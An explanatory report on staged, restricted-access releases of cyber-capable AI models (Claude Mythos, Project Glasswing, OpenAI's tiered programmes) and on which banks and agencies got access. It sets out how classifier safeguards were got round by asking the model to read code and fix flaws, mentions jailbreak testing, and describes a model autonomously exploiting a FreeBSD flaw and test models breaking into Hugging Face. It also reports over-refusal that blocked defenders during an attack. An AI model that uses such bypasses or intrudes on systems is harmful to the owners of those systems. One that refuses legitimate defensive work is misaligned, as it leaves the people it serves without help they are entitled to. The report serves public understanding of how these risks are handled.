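# Releasing an AI model to selected sectors first, and how confidentiality limits what outsiders can check

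## What is a restricted-access release, and what happened with Claude Mythos?

A restricted-access release makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available only to organisations that its developer has chosen or vetted. The practice became widely known in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that reads and writes text and computer code. Anthropic held it back because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, to help them defend their own systems and the shared software that others depend on.

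Other developers also restrict access to some models. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, runs a programme for vetted users called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI obtained US government clearance for a "limited preview" of its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Between the laboratory and the public

A restricted-access release falls between two more familiar arrangements, internal use and general availability. With internal use, only the developer's staff work with the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. With general availability, anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use it, including academics, journalists, competitors and some criminals. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview".

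Anthropic restricted access mainly by choosing which customers could use the model. These partners reached it through Anthropic's programming interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, much as they would any other Claude model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it returned.

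Although Anthropic withheld the model from the public, it published a 244-page model card, the technical document that developers usually issue alongside a new product. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the company had never before published a model card without also selling the model.

The arrangement was meant to provide differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders better or earlier use of a capability than potential attackers get. Anthropic described this as giving defenders a "head start".

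### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose hundreds of banks use the same free program to read incoming payment messages. Each message contains the length of the sender's name, followed by the name itself. The program reserves memory for 64 characters, then copies in as many characters as the stated length. Ordinary names fit. But if the stated length is 500, the program writes 436 characters past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever is stored next to it in memory.

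The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A flaw that only made the program print dates in the wrong order would be a bug but not a vulnerability. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability. A message that reliably crashes the bank's system is already a crude exploit. A far more valuable one arranges the 436 stray characters so that the computer keeps running but carries out the attacker's instructions. Writing that second message can take much more skill than finding the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate capabilities, and notes that an attacker needs both.

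Suppose an outside researcher notices the missing check on 1 March. The flaw is a zero-day because nobody at the program's maker knows of it, so the maker has had no days in which to fix it. Anthropic uses the word, as this report does, for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. In some studies, the word covers only flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them. By that narrower definition, the payment flaw is not a zero-day, since no one has used it in an attack, and "thousands of zero-days" would be a much more alarming count than Anthropic meant, because attackers would already have used every one of those flaws.

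The next step is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. In this example, confirming the flaw is easy because the researcher can send the long message to a test copy and watch it crash. Its severity depends on the circumstances. The flaw is critical if anyone on the internet can send the program a message, but less so if only another bank can. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm. A login page that admits the wrong person does not crash, so somebody has to work out what the page was supposed to do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that Anthropic published with its announcement, describes a triage in two stages. The model reviews its own bug reports, and then professional human reviewers validate the most severe ones before anything goes to the software's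 maintainers.

On 3 March the researcher reports the flaw to the maker privately and promises to publish only after a fix or a deadline. This is called coordinated disclosure. The deadline is commonly 90 days, which here would be 1 June. Anthropic allows itself up to 45 days more, which would be 16 July. The maker fixes the flaw with a line or two of code that rejects any name longer than 64 characters, and releases this patch on 20 April. The flaw then gets a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities, so that banks and security firms can be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

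After a patch is released, a bank that has not installed it is still exposed, and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues call flaws that are known but not yet fixed everywhere N-days. They argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because once a flaw is disclosed, only the time needed to write an exploit delays a mass attack.

The invented flaw is similar to a real one, but simpler. For 17 years FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on many servers, contained code that copied data from an incoming network message into a space with 96 bytes free. The only length check allowed up to 400 bytes, so an attacker could write 304 bytes too many. Carlini and colleagues report that, with no human help after the initial request, Mythos Preview found the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-4747, and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take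 full control of an affected server.

### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a flaw. They read the code, guess which inputs the programmer forgot about, and test the guess. Only then does the attacker write a malicious message, or the defender a length check. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work. They attribute its ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, and say the same gains made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If that is right, a developer cannot simply train a model to have the defensive skills without the offensive ones.

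Writing exploits can also help defenders judge how serious a flaw is. The working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw showed that a standard protection against this type of overflow did not apply to that piece of code, so the flaw deserved urgent attention. From reading the code alone, Anthropic's researchers might have concluded that the protection would block any attack.

Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the same double use in a speech on 1 May, which Kutler and Weldon quote. She said that the model's speed at detecting vulnerabilities could help firms repair their own systems, or help a malicious user find and exploit weaknesses in them.

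In Anthropic's post, Carlini and colleagues predict that language models will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can remove flaws before new code ships. But attackers could have the advantage at first, they say, if developers release such models carelessly. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random inputs until something breaks. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would find more flaws with them, and attackers did. Today fuzzers are a routine part of defence.

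That early period is worrying because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and one machine that still has it, while a defender has to find the flaw, triage it, write the patch and get everybody to install it. A model that speeds up finding flaws does not automatically speed up installing patches. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks, more than its ability to find flaws, and that this was a primary motive for the limited release.

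In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so restricted access could give defenders only a short head start. The case for it therefore assumes that the chosen defenders are the ones whose repairs protect the most people, and that they can finish a useful share of those repairs before the capability spreads.

### The Mythos case, March to November 2026

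The public learned of Claude Mythos on 26 March, when the magazine Fortune revealed its existence after Anthropic inadvertently exposed a draft blog post. The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% on the news, before almost anyone outside Anthropic could have checked the claim.

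Anthropic officially announced the restricted release on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it named twelve launch partners, including itself, and said that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. It reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser, and promised a public account of the work within 90 days.

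About five weeks later, in mid-May, Anthropic loosened the programme's confidentiality terms and began telling partners they could share findings with outsiders (Babu, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). On 2 June, it extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

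A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. These are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted the speed of the change, since less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

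Within days, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, citing national security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

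Anthropic has kept this paired arrangement. It released version 5.1 of both models on 1 September, with Mythos still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes, while everyone else can use Fable.

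The public release of Fable 5 let outsiders examine a model of the same class for most purposes. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the fallback, and that in those sessions it performed much as Mythos 5 did. But in Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, so ordinary users still could not measure the ability that had justified withholding Mythos Preview.

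### Who was in a position to judge

In April 2026 the only people who could judge the model first-hand were Anthropic's staff, employees of the roughly fifty partners Anthropic had selected, and a small number of government testers. The most important of these testers for public evidence was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute judged the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Everyone else, including most of the world's security researchers, had to rely on what people with access chose, or were allowed, to publish.

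Two kinds of confidentiality limited what Carlini and colleagues could publish. The first was coordinated disclosure, which keeps the details of each flaw private until it is patched or a deadline passes. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found by 7 April were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. The researchers acknowledge that withholding these details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

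The other came from contracts. Quartz (2026) reported that partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until the change in May. Anthropic says that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. Whoever wanted it, such a promise has no 90-day deadline. It can also cover facts that would not help an attacker but matter a great deal to anyone assessing the model, such as how many of its reports proved false or whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaws.

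By 19 May, two organisations, the security company Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had publicly said that Mythos found more flaws than their standard processes could have found. Outsiders could not tell whether the partners that said nothing had seen the same results or much weaker ones.

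## How does a developer give a capability to a few organisations first?

Before any Glasswing partner could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to decide who would get the model, how they would access it and what they could use it for. Later it had to decide when to give others access. OpenAI faced the same decisions with its own models and at first made them very differently.

### Choosing partners and checking their security

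Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. When it added about 150 partners in June, it said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Since the estimate covers only most partners, it was a guide to selection, not a strict requirement.

This test measures how widely the code is used, regardless of the size of its maintainer. Many of the June partners were companies or nonprofits that maintain code other organisations rely on. In the invented example, hundreds of banks use the same payment program. If the program's maker has the model, one patch can protect all the banks. If only one bank has the model, it can find and report the flaw, but the others stay exposed until the maker releases a fix.

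Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anyone who steals a partner's login can use the model as the partner does, and may also find the partner's list of unpatched flaws.

From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to have accounts that resist phishing, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Such an account might replace the password, which a user could type into a fake login page, with a physical security key that doesn't work there. Organisations could instead attest that their staff login system had this protection.

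### Delivery, permitted uses and logs

Partners could send requests to Mythos Preview but never received a copy of it. The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, slow their requests, change its safeguards or end their access. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

Selling through a cloud company weakens some of the developer's control. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it may know less about who is making a request and why when the request arrives through another company's platform. It said it might therefore limit access to its more permissive models on those platforms.

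Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic says this work includes looking for flaws, writing patches, checking new code before release and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent memory errors like the one in the payment program. Anthropic also lists penetration testing, in which a defender simulates an attack to learn how a real attacker would get in.

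A penetration tester and a criminal may ask a model for the same thing. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed, which the request usually doesn't show. A developer therefore has to rely partly on vetting its users and partly on classifiers that screen requests.

In May, OpenAI showed how the screening can vary with the user, using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and instead offered a tool for detecting vulnerable versions of React. For a vetted user in Trusted Access for Cyber, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run it against a live website. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built the live attack and showed that it worked by breaking into a test machine. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did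 not intend it to be significantly more skilled.

Logging lets the developer check what users do once they have access. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through cloud companies. A single request to explain code can look innocent, and an attack may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic says it does not train new models on this data, records every time a person looks at it, and deletes nearly all of it after 30 days.

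Not all customers welcomed the rule. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the policy had real drawbacks for its dealings with them. A security team might hesitate because its requests may contain private code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which would make the logs worth stealing.

### What the partners paid

The list price was $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million returned, so a large job was expensive for a volunteer project but cheap for a bank. For example, a partner that sent 400 million tokens of code and instructions and got back 40 million would pay $10,000 for the tokens sent and $5,000 for those returned, or $15,000 in total.

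Few early partners would have had to pay even that, because of the credits. If Anthropic had split the full $100 million evenly among the first fifty organisations, each would have had $2 million, enough for about 130 jobs of this size. But Anthropic meant the credits to cover later participants too. It separately committed to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose software anyone can use and inspect.

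Mythos 5 then cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, which reduces the cost of the same job to $6,000. Price was a weaker barrier than selection, because prices were falling that fast and an organisation could not buy Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval.

### Widening and withdrawing access

By June, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic could not reach that many by picking partners one by one.

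On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program that security teams can apply to join. All three tiers include the company's most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1 and later releases. Approved teams also face fewer classifiers that block requests. Members of Glasswing, which began as a closed list, move into the tier called Specialized Access.

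A developer can also withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic received the government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling both. Vetted partners who had upgraded to Mythos 5 lost it along with everyone else, although Anthropic's other models kept running. A defender who builds a repair programme around a hosted model therefore risks losing the model within hours if the developer or a government decides to withdraw it.

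### How tightly to restrict a skill

A 2025 framework for differential access, which predates Mythos Preview, describes three broad approaches for developers. They can promote access by spreading a capability widely and helping defenders adopt it, manage access by giving more access to users they have checked, or deny access by default and admit only a few users.

The choice depends mainly on how capable the model is. The framework borrows a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (the skill of a human expert) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A developer should go by the highest score in any area, so a model that rates 2 at one kind of cyber work and 5 at another should face the restrictions suited to a 5. The developer then considers which defenders matter most to other people's security and which of them can keep the model safe.

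If a model can write a working exploit for a known flaw and its developer promotes access, a school's only computer technician can use it to test whether last night's patch worked. A criminal can also use it to find schools that have not installed the patch. This risk may be acceptable if the model is weak, or if models that anyone can download already do this equally well. In those cases, the developer can put its effort into helping schools use the tool.

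A developer that manages access might let operating system makers and large security companies automate whole attacks for testing. Smaller security firms and independent researchers could use the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a campaign against a particular target. Everybody else would get a model that declines both requests. OpenAI's three versions of GPT-5.5 follow this pattern closely.

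Under the strictest approach, only a handful of defenders can ask the model for an exploit. In an extreme form, the operator lets almost nobody else use the model, runs the attack tests itself and gives each organisation its results. The framework reserves such restrictions for extremely dangerous systems, such as a model that gives poorly funded hackers the abilities of a state, or one that finds flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure stops working.

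Glasswing in April was closest to this third approach. One danger of this approach is that attackers may steal the model, build an equivalent or adopt a slightly older one that anyone can download, while most defenders still have nothing comparable. This becomes more likely the longer the list stays short. But a developer can relax the restrictions while the capability is still dangerous by adding safeguards that stop most users from accessing it, as Anthropic did with Fable.

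### A closed list

Anthropic had only about fifty partners, so it could examine each one and did not need a classifier good enough for a public release. But contractors and suppliers who are not on the list of partners may also have access to the model.

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and used it regularly over the next two weeks. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor.

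Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through an outside vendor's environment. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence that the incident affected its own systems. The group that gained access had not used the model for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), so there is no sign here that the leak led to an attack.

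It was still a serious failure of the arrangement. If Bloomberg's account is right, strangers got past the restriction within a day and were still using the model two weeks later. Checking the partners' security would not have prevented this, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers. Tech Brew noted that the forum group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

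Even if no one outside it gets access, a closed list can fail by leaving out defenders who need help. Both of Anthropic's criteria favour established organisations. A town's water utility is unlikely to maintain code that affects 100 million people, and it may not have the staff to meet demanding security requirements. The utility still benefits when its suppliers find and fix flaws in the software it buys, but those fixes don't help with a badly configured server or a program the utility wrote itself.

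Anthropic set up a separate scheme for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, worth up to $15 million in credits. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, but only for publicly available models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. But the scheme did not include the model that Anthropic considered most capable of finding vulnerabilities.

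### Verified users on graded tiers

OpenAI based access on the user's identity. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer preparing a patch or from an intruder who has stolen the code. Filters strict enough to stop the intruder had also been hindering the programmer. Under the programme, individuals could verify their identity to face fewer refusals, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only level. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits.

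On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that could, among other things, analyse a finished program without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this expansion with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview.

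OpenAI said that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that clear criteria and increasingly automatic identity checks should determine who gets access. This is a good argument against the favouritism of a closed list, since under OpenAI's approach a skilled researcher with no famous employer can at least apply. But a person's identity is only weak evidence of what they will do. A verified user can turn to crime or lose control of an account, and with thousands of users the developer has far more behaviour to monitor. OpenAI also restricted its top tier, at first giving GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

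By September OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's original design. Its new model, Astra, was the first it planned to release that met the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety policy. Under the right conditions, it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get full access to those abilities. The group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to let in more users through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was satisfied with how the model behaved.

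OpenAI also chose a short list of organisations when it judged the capability dangerous enough. Outsiders knew less about who was on that list than about who was in Glasswing, because Anthropic had named Glasswing's launch partners. The two companies' disagreement in April now seems to have been mostly about how dangerous their models were at the time.

Astra's other users faced stricter refusals. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still let through about one in twelve. OpenAI also accepted that Astra might refuse legitimate work, such as finding and patching a flaw.

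### One model in two versions

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic built the restriction into the product. Fable's classifiers check requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Whenever a request triggers a classifier, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

Anthropic can turn off the classifiers one subject at a time. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for selected biomedical researchers that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but keep the cyber safeguards. A hospital laboratory could then work on gene therapy without getting a tool for breaking into networks.

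The public gains a lot from this design because most people never ask for the dangerous skills. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, compared with 45.7% for Opus 4.8. Under a closed list, the public would have had to use the weaker model for every task.

But the arrangement depends on the classifiers. A user who finds a reliable way around them, known as a universal jailbreak, in effect gets access to Mythos without being vetted. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding one, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them require enough time and resources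 that it can catch users before they do much harm.

The June order shows how hard it is to draw the line. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's account. Even so, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a classifier that allows repairs will also allow some searching for flaws.

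Stricter classifiers can also block defenders. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but its requests were refused, and it had no time to apply for a higher tier in the middle of an attack. It turned instead to a Chinese model that anyone can download, Forlini reports.

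### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also delayed giving its own staff full use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

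Johnson's article merges this pause with another decision from the same essay, to delay the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. The six weeks apply only to training. The pause in general release has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic decides it has met the condition for release.

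In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. The pause applies that view to Anthropic's own products. In June, the company judged its classifiers strong enough for it to release a Mythos-class model to the public. By November, it no longer thought they were good enough for the models that came next.

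The pause applies to general release, and its effect on vetted users is less clear. Under the October terms, members of the Cyber Verification Program are due to get new models as they arrive. If Anthropic keeps to those terms during the pause, approved security teams may again have models that the public does not, as the Glasswing partners did in April.

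## Why were banks among the first, and who was left out?

Anthropic chose its partners mainly for the software they maintain, but most of the software a bank maintains is for its own use. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the twelve launch partners Anthropic named in April. Ten of the others were technology and security companies, and the last was the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software. Yet at least two more Wall Street banks had the model within about a week. By the end of May, the governor of the Bank of England was publicly complaining that British banks still didn't have it.

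### Why finance is an early candidate

Large banks run a lot of old software. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* describes American banks as mixing state-of-the-art tools with decades-old programs. Old code isn't always worse than new code, but a bank has to repair it without stopping payments, and the programmers who understood it may have retired.

Banks also rent computing from the same few cloud companies, and regulators worry that an AI agent able to exploit a flaw at one of these companies could reach many banks at once. The risk is similar to the invented example of a payment program that hundreds of banks use, but it is larger, and a bank cannot patch a machine in somebody else's data centre.

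Trouble at one bank can hurt others whose computers are sound. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B £200 million by four o'clock, and Bank B is counting on that money to pay Bank C. If an intruder forces Bank A to shut down its payment system at three, Bank B must borrow the money or miss its own payment. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said no country could protect itself by looking after only its own banks "because they're all so heavily interconnected" (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*).

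A list of flaws is useful only to an organisation that can fix them. Large banks have the money and staff to do so, but many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software don't. Supervisors can also make banks act. According to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, can require a bank with serious weaknesses in its technology to follow a repair plan with milestones, deadlines and dedicated resources. By late May, American banks with access to Mythos were making emergency repairs that could interrupt service to customers.

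Like banks, power companies run old equipment, share suppliers and cause losses far beyond their own customers when they fail. But they were poorly represented among the first Glasswing partners, as Anthropic acknowledged in June. So the nature of banking makes it a sensible early choice but doesn't explain why banks came before power companies. That was probably in large part because two of the most powerful economic officials in the United States were pressing the banks to act.

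### The April meeting and the Wall Street banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent closed-door meeting with the heads of some of the largest American banks, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America. According to *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems.

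*Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that the Trump administration also encouraged banks to use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. Several large financial institutions that Anthropic had not named already had access or expected it within days.

The banks soon confirmed some of this. On 13 April, David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, told analysts, "We have the model," and said the bank was working closely with Anthropic. Morgan Stanley was testing it too. JPMorganChase's Jamie Dimon said Mythos "shows a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed".

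The officials' influence on Anthropic's choice is harder to establish. Goldman may already have been one of the forty or so partners that Anthropic left unnamed on 7 April, in which case the meeting did not affect its selection. No public record shows Bessent or Powell asking Anthropic to admit anyone. But a Treasury warning about a model gives a bank chief a strong reason to ask for access to it, and the administration was openly encouraging banks to test this one. Official pressure is the most likely reason that access spread so quickly from one bank to several.

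Other governments gave similar warnings but had no model to offer. Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives that week. In mid-April, the ECB's supervisors were preparing to ask banks how ready they were. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026), a Reuters report, says the supervisors planned to ask through their regular contact with bank staff, without calling in the chief executives as Washington had.

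### The banks that had to wait

The first banks left out were American community banks, small lenders that each serve a town or region. None were among the launch partners. Their trade association, the ICBA, raised their concerns with members of Glasswing. In April it set up a task force and advisory group with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA ensures community bank perspective is represented in AI security discussions*.

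Banks left out of the early release relied on firms with access to the model to find flaws in the software they all used. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* gives JPMorganChase as an example of such a firm, though until mid-May confidentiality terms limited what it could formally share.

On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said UK financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week" (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). The banks were still waiting on 29 May. Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the matter had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration". He could not explain why the process differed from one company to another.

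Bailey's explanation fits White's promise, since a company that did not intend to give access would be unlikely to have announced a date. It also fits Anthropic's statement that it had worked with the US government for several weeks before the June expansion. But Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026) does not quote the company giving that explanation. An Anthropic spokesperson said only that it was working hard to expand access and that Mythos needed more careful handling because it was more capable than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic may have been waiting for the US government and also hesitating for its own reasons.

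Even the June expansion left Britain's access unclear. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the Financial Times learned the names of fourteen of the countries involved, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, but not the UK. The list was incomplete, because Anthropic had counted more than fifteen countries, and the list did not show which of the new partners were banks.

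Euro-area banks had no access to the model and no date for getting it. Talks between the European Union and Anthropic about giving them access had stalled by 22 May, and ActuIA found no European bank among the partners. The following week, the ECB summoned the banks it supervises to discuss the risks.

Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, said an attacker could now work backwards from a software patch to the flaw it fixes in about thirty minutes, a job that used to take weeks. In the payment example, an attacker who spotted the new length check would know what kind of message to send. A bank that takes two weeks to install the patch is therefore exposed for almost all of that time.

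Banks outside Glasswing benefit from the patches that follow its partners' findings, but they also have to install more patches, and faster, without having had the chance to look for the flaws beforehand.

### OpenAI's offers

OpenAI offered nine large UK banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its more permissive model for vetted defenders. Santander and NatWest already had access under existing agreements. Cyber Daily reports that OpenAI had by then also supplied banks in the EU and Canada. Some banks without Mythos could therefore still use an advanced model.

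Japan accepted a similar offer after its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, in Tokyo. FStech's *OpenAI gives Japanese banks access to most powerful cyber model* names the recipients as the country's three largest banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui. Anthropic had reportedly agreed earlier in May to give the same banks Mythos Preview. They apparently did not have it yet, since Katayama said that the government and the banks still expected to get the model.

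How much the British and Japanese banks lost by using OpenAI's model instead of Mythos depends on how the two models compare. Anthropic said Mythos was stronger, while the UK AI Security Institute found that they performed similarly in its tests. If the institute was right, the excluded banks mainly lost time, waiting about seven weeks for a model that was roughly as good.

### Supervisors without the model

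Some of the public bodies responsible for protecting banks could not use Mythos either. The first known case was CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Banks and power companies often look to CISA to learn which threats to deal with first. In April, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA did not have the model, although the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, was using it.

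It is unclear why CISA was left out. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like", but Axios could not establish whether that had slowed its efforts to get access. The government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models doesn't explain the omission either. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after that dispute, yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had Mythos.

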